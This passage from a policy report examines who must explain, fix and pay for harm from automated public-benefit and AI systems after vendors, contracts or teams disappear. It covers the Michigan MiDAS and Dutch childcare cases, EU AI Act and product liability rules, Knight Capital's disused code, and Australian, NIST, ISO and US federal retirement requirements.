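Michigan did pay, which supports the general view. But only about a fifth of the people wrongly accused were eligible for the settlement, mainly because of the six-month time limit for suing. Someone whose tax refund the state took in April 2014 had until October 2014 to sue, but the state's auditor did not publish a critical report on MiDAS until June 2015. Before then, most people had little reason to suspect the system. The thyroid alert at Brigham and Women's Hospital failed for 39 months before anyone noticed, more than six times as long as Michigan's limit. Starting the time limit when the harm is discovered would avoid much of this problem, but it would leave governments exposed to old claims for longer.

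Immunity under federal law blocked other claims against the state, and qualified immunity blocked those against its officials. Until 2022 it was unclear whether Michigan's constitution offered a way around these immunities. A city has less protection than a state under the federal civil-rights statute, but people suing it generally have to show that its own policy or custom caused the harm.

Evidence also weakens while the courts decide who can sue whom. Geskey gave conflicting answers about when he took charge of the policy group. The head of the team that drafted the fraud forms could not recall whether anyone had discussed due process, and witnesses disagreed about whether FAST's employees had helped write them. These people were at least available to question. If FAST had dissolved and its engineers had dispersed, the plaintiffs would have had to reconstruct the design from whatever documents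 the agency had kept.

The case also shows why suing individuals is a poor substitute for suing the organisation when staff have changed. Moffett-Massey's name appeared on the questionnaires under "authorized by", but MiDAS was nearly complete when she became director. Debra Singleton, who ran the unit that collected the money, said she knew nothing of the reported error rate, and she had no power to stop collections. The appeals court would not hold either supervisor liable for a defect unless evidence linked that person to it. This requirement is fair to officials, but a claimant can't easily find such evidence when several people each controlled a small part of the system.

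Money was less of an obstacle in Michigan, because the legislature could set aside $20 million. A private clinic or small lender cannot raise taxes, and may fail along with its vendor. Its patients or customers would then have a valid claim that nobody could pay, unless the clinic or lender had insurance.

### Current dates for the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 divides duties between a system's deployer and its provider, the party that places the system on the market under its own name. The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits. The hypothetical city's model would probably be high-risk if the city were in the EU.

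These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as the city's, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into other products, as the leasing trade association Leaseurope (2026) explains. Until then, people harmed by such a system must rely on other laws.

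### Keeping a bankrupt provider's documents

Article 18 requires providers to keep certain documents available to national authorities for ten years after placing a high-risk system on the market. These include the technical documentation, records of the provider's quality controls and its formal declaration that the system complies with the Act. Each member state must decide how the documents will stay available if a provider based there goes bankrupt or stops operating within the ten years.

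The documents kept under Article 18 would help a regulator find out how the vendor had trained and tested the city's model. They would help the city much less, because they are for the authorities and the article gives deployers no right to a copy. It also doesn't require anyone to keep the trained model or a working copy of the code, as an escrow deposit would. The article leaves open who stores the documents and who pays, so the protection may vary a good deal between countries.

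### What deployers must monitor and suspend

Article 26 comes closest to making the deployer answerable by default. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such products.

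Under the article, a deployer must normally inform the provider first after a serious incident. If it can't reach the provider, it must report to the authority itself, usually within 15 days. So the city couldn't use an unreachable vendor as an excuse for not reporting.

By the fifth year the city would be breaking several of these rules, since it would have nobody with the competence and authority to oversee its model. But the duty to suspend applies only if someone has a reason for concern, and a city that no longer monitors its model may not have one. Six months of logs would also be too short to show when a slow failure began. And the Act lets each member state decide how far its regulators can fine public bodies, so the city might face no fine.

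The Act does not create a claim for damages. The Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, but in February 2025 it announced it would withdraw the proposal. An affected person can still seek damages under national law or the EU's data-protection regulation, the GDPR. Under the GDPR, an organisation that decides why and how to process personal data must compensate people for damage from unlawful processing unless it proves it was not in any way responsible. For the housing benefit, that organisation would be the city.

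### When repairing a system makes the deployer its provider

Suppose the vendor has gone and the city hires engineers to retrain the model for the new earnings limit. Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it makes a "substantial modification" to the system, puts its own name on it, or changes the purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in its conformity assessment (the formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements) and it either affects compliance with those requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

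Routine retraining that the vendor had planned for would probably not count, but rebuilding the model with new data and different inputs might well. If it did, the city would need its own technical documentation, quality controls and conformity assessment. The original provider must normally cooperate with the new one and hand over the necessary information, but a company that no longer exists can't do this.

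The rule is reasonable, because whoever redesigns a system should have to show that the new version works. But it has an awkward effect on abandoned systems, because the city takes on more duties if it tries to repair the model than if it leaves it alone, at least until Article 26 requires it to suspend use. A city with little money may find it easier to comply by switching the model off and reviewing applications by hand.

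### Systems already in use

Article 111 applies a similar test to older systems. The Act's high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market before a cut-off date only if its design later changes significantly. The 2024 text set the cut-off at 2 August 2026, when the rules were then due to start. The Commission's proposal to delay the rules moved the cut-off to match the new start date. On that basis, the cut-off for stand-alone systems is 2 December 2027.

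For systems intended for public authorities, this exemption is temporary. Their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the systems have not changed. A bank's credit-scoring model has no such deadline. If the bank installed it in 2025 and never significantly changes its design, the high-risk rules may never apply, even if the bank's customers change considerably. The Act's bans on certain practices, the GDPR and banking law still apply. But the exemption gives the bank a reason to leave an old model alone, even though models that have not been updated for years are the most likely to have drifted.

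A system whose provider has disappeared is particularly likely to fit this description, since nobody is left to redesign it.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, lets an injured person claim compensation without a contract or proof of fault, if they can show that a product was defective and caused the damage. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's machines or the vendor's. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under a 1985 directive that did not clearly cover software.

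The new directive sets out whom an injured person can claim from if the manufacturer is hard to reach:

| Situation | Who can be liable |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer is in the EU | The manufacturer, and the maker of any defective component that caused the defect |
| The manufacturer is outside the EU | Also the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative; if there is neither, the company that stores and ships the product |
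| Nobody in these groups can be identified in the EU | A distributor that fails to name one of them, or its own supplier, within a month of a request |
| Another party substantially modified the product and then supplied it or put it into service | That party, as a manufacturer |
| The liable parties are insolvent or no longer exist | Possibly a national compensation scheme |

Online marketplaces can also be liable in some cases, on much the same terms as distributors.

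The chain works well when the missing manufacturer was outside the EU, but badly when it was an EU company that has gone bankrupt. Suppose an American company's software gives a patient in Lyon the wrong dose of a drug, and the company then closes. The patient can claim against the company's European importer. If the manufacturer was a bankrupt French company, there is no importer, and the distributor can apparently escape liability by naming the manufacturer, which leaves the patient with a claim against a company with no money. For this situation, the directive says only that member states "may" use or create compensation schemes, preferably without public funds.

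The rule on components could matter more for AI than for most products. If a failed vendor built its dosing software on another company's language model, and a defect in that model caused the injury, the patient can claim from the model's developer, which is likely to be larger and solvent. The patient would still need to show that the fault lay in the model and not in the vendor's instructions to it. Courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses, but these powers are little use against a company that no longer exists.

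Most harm from benefit systems falls outside the directive, which covers death, physical and recognised psychological injury, damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It does not cover financial loss or discrimination alone. The bus driver waiting for her money could not claim under it, and neither could most of the people MiDAS accused, even if they had lived in the EU. Merely using the software does not make the hospital in Lyon liable under the directive, although the patient could sue the hospital under French medical law.

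### When a buyer takes over a failed vendor's liabilities

In the United States, a person harmed by a failed vendor's system may look to the company that bought the vendor's assets. The general rule protects the buyer. A company that buys another's code, equipment and customer list does not inherit its debts unless one of four traditional exceptions applies:

- the buyer agreed to take on the liabilities, expressly or by its conduct
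- the sale was a merger in all but name
- the buyer is merely the old company continuing under a new name, usually with the same owners
- the parties arranged the sale to escape the seller's creditors

The larger firm that bought the assets of the city's vendor kept two of the vendor's engineers and took over the support contract. Keeping two engineers would probably not make the firm a continuation of the vendor. When it took over the contract, it accepted a duty to maintain the model from then on, but it owed that duty to the city, and the duty ended when the contract expired. The bus driver could probably not recover damages from the firm, since American negligence law rarely compensates strangers for purely financial loss.

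A minority of states go further. In 1977 California's supreme court held a company liable for a defective ladder made by its predecessor, because the company had bought the business and continued the same product line. The injured man could no longer recover from the predecessor, and the buyer was benefiting from the predecessor's reputation. Michigan has had a broad rule since 1976, based on whether the buyer continues the seller's enterprise, though its supreme court later limited the rule to cases where nobody can usefully sue the seller. These rules developed for physical products that injured people. Whether AI software counts as a product under them is unsettled and varies between states.

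### Sales "free and clear" of claims

A buyer can get stronger protection by buying the assets from a bankrupt company. The Bankruptcy Code allows a court to approve a sale "free and clear" of other parties' interests in the property. Many courts read this to include claims that the buyer is liable as the seller's successor, so a person harmed by the system can claim only against the sale proceeds, along with the other creditors. The rule raises the price buyers will pay, which helps creditors as a group. It may also persuade a buyer to keep running a system that would otherwise be shut down. But it leaves very little for people who don't yet know that the system has harmed them.

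General Motors' bankruptcy tested the limits of this protection. In 2009 the company sold most of its business to a new company, under an order that barred many claims over older cars. In 2014 the new company began recalling cars whose ignition switches could turn off while the car was moving, which also disabled the airbags. A federal appeals court in New York ruled in 2016 that the order did not block owners' claims over the switch, because the old company knew or should have known about the defect and had not properly notified them that the sale might end their rights.

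If the same reasoning applied to AI, a vendor's hidden knowledge of a fault could leave its buyer open to claims. But if the vendor could not reasonably have discovered the fault, a newspaper notice may be enough for people it cannot identify. A vendor seldom has the names of everyone its model has scored, since the deployer holds that list. The bus driver could therefore lose a claim over an earlier delay because she never saw the notice of a bankruptcy she had no reason to follow.

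People harmed only after the sale are in a stronger position because courts have been reluctant to hold that a sale order binds someone who had not yet been injured and had no chance to object. The order also doesn't relieve the buyer of responsibility for its own conduct, such as retraining the model badly or ignoring reports that it is failing.

### Who must explain, fix and pay after each loss

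The table below covers cases where the deployer still exists and the system is still running. The AI Act entries apply to high-risk systems once the new dates have passed.

| What has gone | Who must explain | Who must fix or stop the system | Who must pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor | The deployer. EU regulators may also have the vendor's documents under Article 18. | The deployer. A buyer of the vendor's assets must help only if it took over the contract. | The deployer for its own breaches, subject to immunity and time limits. For injury or property damage in the EU, possibly an importer or component maker. In the US, sometimes the buyer. |
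| The contract, with the vendor still in business | The deployer. In the EU, the provider must still answer to regulators. | The deployer. In the EU, the provider must still correct a system that it finds does not comply with the AI Act. | The deployer, and the vendor for its own earlier failures if the claim is still in time. |
| The deployer's team | The deployer as an organisation, usually through its most senior official. | The deployer, which must give someone the authority and skills. The vendor must help if its contract requires it. | The deployer. Former staff rarely pay, and only for what they did themselves. |

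## What remains to be answered for after a system is switched off?

Suppose the city switches off its screening model. The model can no longer delay anyone's benefit, but the program and its service account are still on the server. The city's files still contain earlier applicants' scores, and the tax office may have copied some of them. The bus driver, who waited six weeks for her money, may have borrowed to pay her rent. Decommissioning, the planned retirement of a system, therefore has to cover leftover software and accounts, records, and the effects on people, as well as the shutdown.

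### Knight Capital's disused code

Technical leftovers usually cost little to remove, but forgetting them can be very expensive. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million because of a feature it had stopped using nine years earlier. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, investigated, and its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) explains what went wrong. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

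Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to stock exchanges. An old feature called Power Peg used a counter to add up the shares already traded and stop sending orders once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. If Power Peg ran again after that, it would keep sending orders even when the customer's order was complete.

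In July 2012 Knight prepared code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. Knight intended the new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check. On 1 August the flag therefore started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

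That morning, before the market opened at 9:30, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned Power Peg. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. In the first 45 minutes of trading, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades. Knight's engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This made it worse, because Power Peg then started on those servers too.

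Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under a rule on brokers' access to the markets. Eleven months after the loss, Knight's parent company merged with another trading firm.

Like the dormant AI agents that Arrakis found, Power Peg could restart without anyone deciding that it should. It was ordinary software, and no vendor or team had disappeared. It was also not an orphaned system between 2003 and 2012, because it produced nothing that anyone relied on. Knight regularly reviewed its controls but never considered unused code in those reviews. A city that keeps its old screening model as a backup runs a similar risk, because an engineer who reverses a faulty update could bring back the old model and its old earnings limit.

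### Cloud addresses that strangers can take over

A retired system can also leave references to itself on other computers. An organisation that rents a cloud service often adds an entry to the internet's directory of names, so that a name under its own web address directs visitors to the service. If the organisation cancels the service but forgets to remove the entry, a stranger may be able to rent a service under the same cloud name and receive those visitors.

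Frieß, Gattermayer and colleagues looked for real cases of this in *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (2024). In January 2020 they began monitoring about 1.5 million names that pointed to cloud services, many of them belonging to governments, universities and large companies. After three years they were monitoring 3.1 million names and had found 20,904 hijacks, a third of which lasted more than 65 days. Attackers had succeeded against 31% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, and one organisation lost control of more than 100 names.

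About 75% of the abuse was spam pages that used the trusted name to rank higher in search results. Some attackers also stole cookies, the small files that can keep a user logged in to a website. Frieß and colleagues identified hijacks partly by keywords and other patterns, so they could have missed an attacker who copied the original page carefully.

The study covered cloud services in general, so applying it to AI is an inference. A hosted AI service also needs an address, and other software may keep sending data there after the service closes. If the city's application form still sent families' earnings to an abandoned address, whoever took over the address could receive that data. The city could prevent this by deleting one directory entry, but the team that cancels the cloud service may not manage the directory.

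### What the Dutch risk model left behind

Cleaning up servers and addresses does not help people the system has already harmed. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is probably the best-documented example of how long that harm can last.

According to Frimpong, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model from 2013 to 2019 to select childcare benefit applications that might be fraudulent. The model used nationality as a risk factor and disproportionately selected families with a migration background. Frimpong's source is a 2021 Amnesty International investigation. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but the model's output did not include reasons for the scores.

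The model was only one cause of the harm. The tax authority often demanded a whole year's benefit back over a small error, and for years the courts accepted this. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many of whom had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Some went bankrupt. Youth-protection services removed children from affected families in more than 1,600 cases, though some of these removals might have happened anyway. The government resigned in January 2021.

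Records were part of the problem too. In 2019 the tax authority gave some parents copies of their files with most of the text blacked out, so they could not find out why officials had suspected them. It also kept a separate list of possible fraudsters, which named about 270,000 people when the authority closed it in 2020. Closing the list stopped further searches but could not correct information that staff had already passed to other organisations.

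### Compensation by the end of 2026

The Dutch state pays recognised victims at least €30,000 and offers more to those with greater losses. By early 2026 it had finished nearly all the full assessments of parents' cases, according to a government letter in 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). Claims for additional losses were taking much longer.

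Some of these claims go through a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that the foundation was handling about 300 claims a month in September 2026. The minister responsible said it needed to handle at least 675 a month for every eligible victim to have an offer by the end of 2027. These figures imply that roughly 10,000 claims remained, which would take until about mid-2029 at the existing rate. Parents were waiting 180 days before the foundation took up their claim, according to a newspaper report cited in Moinat's parliamentary questions, *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026).

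Seven people closely involved in the assessments told the newspaper NRC that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims and paid each of them €30,000 or more in compensation (Hart van Nederland, *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen*, 2026). If they are right, the cost was at least €600 million. Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and the extra cases delayed help for actual victims. The ministry will not ask for the money back.

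About seven years after the model went out of use, by Frimpong's dates, the state was also still working out what it owed to the children. *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (EenVandaag, 2026) reports that, despite a promise, officials would not for the time being reassess the files of all the children removed from their homes. A court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent in a ruling published on 25 November 2026, according to *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, parliamentary questions by van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026). In October the government had sent parliament a bill to set clearer steps and deadlines for victims and municipalities, according to Enneking's *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (2026).

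### How organisations come to abandon algorithms

The Dutch state at least tried to repair the harm, which seems unusual. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) studied 40 algorithms that critics had campaigned against, including 24 that organisations had abandoned. They built a timeline of each case from news articles, court documents and other public sources.

They describe six phases, which may overlap, repeat or be absent. People discover the algorithm or the harm it does, then diagnose the problem by testing the algorithm or requesting documents. They share their findings, which often leads to a public dialogue with the organisation. The organisation or a court then makes a decision. The last phase, "death", covers what happens after the algorithm is withdrawn.

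Publicity can shorten this process. Oregon's human services department had spent four years piloting an algorithm to screen child abuse reports, and decided to drop it two weeks after a critical Associated Press story. Cases that went to court took years. In Idaho, an algorithm cut people's home-care budgets, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours on the case before reaching a settlement that guaranteed the original budgets.

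Most organisations in the study neither reopened past decisions nor paid compensation. As far as Johnson and colleagues could tell, employers did not look again at rejected CVs, and child-welfare agencies did not reopen closed investigations. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose care an algorithm had severely reduced, but nothing to hundreds of others in a similar position.

A product that one customer stops using can also continue with other customers or under a new owner. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, which predicted where crimes would occur, its maker renamed itself Geolitica. In 2023 SoundThinking, the maker of ShotSpotter, acquired some of Geolitica's intellectual property, and SoundThinking still maintains versions of the software.

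Johnson and colleagues chose cases with plenty of public information, so their sample favours algorithms that attracted public campaigns. It can't show how often organisations repair harm after a quiet shutdown or a vendor's bankruptcy, and some may have corrected decisions without announcing it. The study also gives too favourable an account of the Dutch government's response, reporting that it paid €30,000 to every falsely accused family. The reports from 2026 describe many people with larger losses who were still waiting, and others who apparently received the payment by mistake.

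### What the A-level algorithm left in the grades

Johnson and colleagues found few mass reversals. One involved A-levels, the British school-leaving exams, which students in more than 160 countries take. In 2020 the exam boards cancelled the exams because of the pandemic and used an algorithm to set the grades. After protests, they withdrew those results and used teachers' grades instead. *The Algorithmic Imprint* (Ehsan, Singh and colleagues, 2022) argues that this was not a complete remedy.

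Researchers interviewed 33 students and 14 teachers in Bangladesh. The exam boards had asked teachers to estimate each student's grade and to rank all the students in each subject, with no ties. The algorithm needed this ranking and the school's past results. A teacher with two equally good students had to place one above the other, and might have given the lower-ranked one a B to make the ranking look consistent.

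The boards released the algorithm's grades on 11 August and withdrew them on 17 August. They then promised that no student would receive less than the teacher's estimate. But teachers had made those estimates while also ranking their students, and nobody asked them to grade again. All the teachers said they would have graded differently without the ranking, and one said it was as if "the ghost of the algorithm" had stayed in the revised results.

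Ehsan and colleagues call this lasting effect an "algorithmic imprint". They trace it to the data and working practices that people create to run an algorithm, which may remain after the algorithm is gone. They also include in the imprint the anxiety students felt and the blame teachers received on results day.

The interviews suggest that ranking affected the grades, but they don't show by how much. Teachers answered a hypothetical question, and the study did not compare their grades with grades given without a ranking. None of the 33 students received a lower grade after the change, and many received a higher one. The effect on grades may therefore have been small for most of them, though even one grade can matter for a university place.

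### Frimpong's six kinds of residue

Frimpong's paper on "AI debris" is the broadest account of what a system leaves behind. It separates six kinds of residue and suggests a way to recognise each:

| Kind | What remains | How an evaluator could recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | General distrust of the organisation | People distrust it even if the system never affected them |
| Accountability | Repairs that are nobody's job | The organisation can't name who is responsible for them |
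| Capability | Lost skills | Staff can't do the task well without the system |
| Data | Labels that the system produced | Current records still contain them |
| Procedural | Working habits built around the system | Staff still follow steps that assume its outputs exist |
| Equity | Unrepaired harm to particular people | Complaints and claims remain open |

If the city switched off its model but staff still sent everyone with irregular earnings to manual review, that habit would be procedural residue, and a new instruction could end it. If nobody remembered how to assess such an application, the city would have lost a capability, and staff would need training to recover it.

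Frimpong illustrates these ideas with the Dutch scandal and an experimental hiring tool at Amazon. The tool rated applicants from one to five stars and had learned from ten years of mostly male hires to mark down CVs that contained the word "women's". Amazon abandoned it after failing to correct the bias reliably. Frimpong suggests that recruiters may have kept habits they picked up from the tool, but concedes that this is an inference and that no independent account shows what happened to Amazon's hiring afterwards. The Dutch example has much better evidence, from a parliamentary inquiry and other investigations that Frimpong summarises.

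The three accounts agree that removing an algorithm does not repair its effects, but they focus on different effects. Ehsan and colleagues would ask what the city changed so that the model could run, such as how staff recorded irregular earnings. Johnson and colleagues would ask whether anyone reopened old cases. Frimpong would also examine the organisation's staff, procedures and reputation. Ehsan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of how these lasting effects form, Johnson and colleagues cover the most cases, and Frimpong's categories are the easiest to turn into a checklist but the least tested. *After Harm* (2025) goes further than any of them, arguing that even reversing harmful decisions is not enough without "moral repair".

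### Frimpong's retirement protocol

Frimpong proposes a 13-step protocol to deal with these residues, each step with evidence that an auditor could check. The organisation first records why it is withdrawing the system, then preserves its outputs and decision logs. It documents what staff really used the system for, reviews past failures and looks for each kind of residue. It must give people a way to challenge old decisions, name an officer responsible for the remaining risks, make corrections, tell the public and keep a record of the lessons.

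The protocol names the responsible officer only at step 9, although somebody has to organise the earlier steps. Naming the officer at the start would be safer. The steps also give little guidance on deleting old code, closing accounts or removing addresses, so an organisation could follow the protocol carefully and still leave something like Power Peg on a server.

A bigger difficulty, which Frimpong recognises, is that the protocol asks an organisation to produce evidence that others could use against it. The organisations most willing to do this voluntarily are probably those with the least to hide. He therefore expects the protocol to work only if regulators or large customers require it and the law gives some protection to organisations that report failures honestly, as it does in aviation. There is no evidence yet that the protocol works in practice.

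### What someone must still be able to do

Someone needs the authority and means to reopen decisions after the system has gone, whatever official decommissioning standards require. In the city, staff would have to reassess each disputed application from the family's original information. If they only deleted the model's score, they might keep a caseworker's note that the score had influenced, much as the exam boards kept the teachers' grades. The city could begin with the families the model flagged after the council raised the earnings limit, since those flags are the most likely to be wrong.

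To find those families, the city needs records of what each family submitted, its score, the threshold at the time and what staff did next. The AI Act requires providers to keep documents for ten years, but that would not help much because those documents describe the system, not the bus driver's case. Deployers must keep logs for six months, which could easily be too short, given that Dutch families were still pursuing claims about seven years after the model was withdrawn. Keeping everything forever would create privacy risks. A reasonable compromise is to keep the records needed for claims in a restricted archive until the deadline for claims has passed, and delete the rest.

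Good records also help the people paying compensation identify victims without guessing. The Dutch state reportedly paid thousands of people who were not victims, and assessing them took time that real victims needed.

Someone must also correct data that other systems have copied. If the city sent its fraud flags to the tax office and a debt-collection agency, correcting its own file would leave both copies unchanged. The EU's GDPR generally requires an organisation that corrects personal data to inform everyone it sent the data to, but the city can do so only if it knows who they are. The city should also check the training data for any replacement model. If that data includes the old model's flags as examples of suspicious applications, the new model may learn to flag the same kinds of families.

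Finally, someone must be able to pay. A dissolved vendor can't, and an official who inherits the old cases may have no budget for them. Paying the bus driver the benefit she missed would cost the city little, but the city might also owe her for late fees or loan interest, and staff would need time to check those losses. If the city ends the model's budget the day it shuts the model down, the money for all this will have to come from another programme.

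## What do existing rules require of owners when a system nears its end?

Liability law mostly applies after a system has harmed someone, but governments and regulators also have rules meant to make organisations prepare for a system's end. This section compares those rules by whether they require a named owner, someone to take over when that owner leaves, a tested exit plan, and a plan and budget for the system's retirement. An exit plan is a prepared way to continue, replace or stop the service when its vendor or contract ends. By the fifth year, the hypothetical city had no working owner, successor, exit plan or retirement budget for its model.

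### Australia's steps for retiring an AI system

The Australian government has one of the most detailed official procedures. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) covers an AI system from design to decommissioning in 42 statements containing 148 criteria. According to Dundas Lawyers, an Australian law firm, agencies must meet the "required" criteria to comply with the standard, while the "recommended" ones are best practice.

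The Digital Transformation Agency's Statements 40 to 42 deal with retirement. *Decommission* applies them to the entire production system and treats retiring a single model or dataset as a separate activity. *Statement 40* requires a decommissioning plan and sets criteria for its scope, impact analysis and notice. *Statement 41* covers the shutdown, and Statement 42 covers the final documentation.

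| Criterion | What the agency must do | What the city would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 142, scope | Identify the parts to shut down, disable, reuse or repurpose, and give the reason | List the model, its nightly job, its service account and the earnings file |
| 143, impact analysis | Assess the effects on operations, stakeholders and compliance duties | Find out who copies the scores and whether staff can work without them |
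| 144, notice | Tell affected people about the retirement in advance | Warn caseworkers and the tax office |
| 145, records | Keep compliance records, including those from the retirement itself | Keep the monthly checks and the shutdown plan |
| 146, disabling | Disable computing resources used only by the system | Stop the nightly job |
| 147, disposal | Securely decommission or repurpose the equipment | Clear the program from the server |

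The impact analysis is probably the most useful step, because it looks for other systems and services that depend on the one being retired. Following Criterion 147 could have prevented Knight Capital's loss, because the firm would have removed Power Peg from its servers. The Digital Transformation Agency's addendum on AI agents extends this criterion to shutting down each agent securely.

The notice criterion is weaker than it looks. It sets no minimum period. Its explanatory notes list what to communicate, including the timetable, the reasons and any alternatives, but Dundas Lawyers describes such notes as guidance that isn't mandatory. The notes also define the affected parties as "employees, partners, and users", which doesn't clearly include the bus driver, since the model scored her but she never used it.

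The planning and shutdown criteria don't require an agency to test its plan, set money aside or reopen old decisions. They also apply at the last stage of the system's life, after someone has decided to retire it. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a training text on AI systems that process personal data, recommends writing the plan when the project begins. It also advises checking for unanswered requests from people about their data before deleting anything.

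### Who owns an Australian government AI system

A separate policy, version 2.0 of the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025), covers ownership. It took effect on 15 December 2025 and applies, with some exceptions, to "non-corporate Commonwealth entities", which include the main government departments. According to the APS Academy, which trains Australian public servants, every AI use covered by the policy must have an accountable owner. Each agency's senior "accountable official" keeps a register of these owners, which the agency shares with the Digital Transformation Agency every six months.

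The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability* expects owners to have the skills to identify risks, or access to someone who does, and allows them to delegate their tasks to other suitable staff. This is close to this report's definition of a system owner, but someone who can identify a risk may still lack the power to stop the system.

An agency must also notify the Digital Transformation Agency when it changes its accountable official. The register is the main safeguard for the ownership of individual systems. If the head of the city's analysts left in January, a six-monthly register could reveal the vacancy by July, but only if somebody checked the names against the current staff list. At the Digital Transformation Agency, each IT system has an owner and each AI use also has an executive sponsor. The two share responsibility, so if one leaves, the other should still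 know that the system exists.

### What the NIST framework and ISO standard require

Many organisations outside government use voluntary frameworks, and two of the best known cover retirement only briefly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Its main provision on retirement, Govern 1.7, calls for processes and procedures for "decommissioning and phasing out AI systems safely", without increasing risks or making the organisation less trustworthy.

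Under another provision, Manage 2.4, an organisation should have ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems that no longer perform as intended, and staff should know whose job that is. The framework also calls for an inventory of AI systems and for contingency processes in case a high-risk system from an outside supplier fails. A careful organisation could build a good retirement procedure from these provisions, but a two-page policy could also satisfy them, because the framework does not specify who must take over from a departing owner, how to test a contingency process or where the money should come from.

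ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, sets requirements for managing AI across an organisation, and companies can hire an auditor to certify that they meet them. The standard's annex lists 38 controls, with separate ones for deployment, monitoring and event logs but none for retirement. A control on human resources covers retirement in part, by requiring the organisation to document the people and skills it uses at various stages, including "transfer and decommissioning". Another control requires the organisation to define and allocate roles.

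A certified organisation may leave out a control if it justifies the decision. The certificate therefore shows customers that the vendor has a management system for AI, but not that anyone has planned how a particular product will end.

### US federal rules on using and buying AI

Two OMB memoranda of 3 April 2025 impose firmer duties on American agencies. In early July 2026, the White House's list of memoranda contained no successor to either.

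OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, requires each agency to have a chief AI officer and to notify OMB within 30 days if that person changes or the post becomes vacant. The memo is less specific about who is responsible for individual systems. Agencies must enable "trained and accountable" officials to accept the risks of AI at the lowest appropriate level, and someone must sign to accept the risk of each high-impact use. If that person leaves, the memo does not require a successor to sign.

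M-25-21 requires an agency to discontinue a high-impact use that does not meet minimum practices, such as testing, monitoring and a way for people to appeal. The main exceptions are limited pilots and waivers. A chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase risks overall or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", and must recertify the waiver every year. The more an agency depends on an old system, the more easily it could probably claim such an impediment.

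The second memorandum, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, covers purchases. It applies to contracts that agencies have put out to tender or renewed since about the end of September 2025. It does not cover common commercial products with some AI built in, such as word processors.

M-25-22 requires contracts to include terms that make it easier to change vendors, which can include a transfer of knowledge, portable data and models, and rights to code produced under the contract. Agencies must also have a process for keeping the parts needed to run and monitor a system available for as long as necessary. Such terms would have helped the hypothetical city far more than its own contract did, but the memo doesn't require anyone to test them by running the system without the vendor.

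The provisions on retirement are less strict. Agencies should, "where practicable", set criteria for ending a system's use, and M-25-22 mentions higher costs, changed needs and worse performance as possible reasons to reconsider it. When an agency decides not to extend a contract, it should immediately start working with the vendor on any continuing access to data. The city's support contract expired without anyone making such a decision, so this work might never have begun.

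Neither memorandum requires agencies to budget for retiring a system. M-25-21 asks for the direct costs and expected savings of each high-impact use, and M-25-22 asks agencies to consider running costs when they review a system's value. OMB's inventory instructions forbid agencies to reuse a retired system's identification number. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* states that agencies may destroy AI-related federal records only under an approved schedule.

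### What agencies did at the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to make their high-impact AI comply with M-25-21 or stop using it. FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their progress and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

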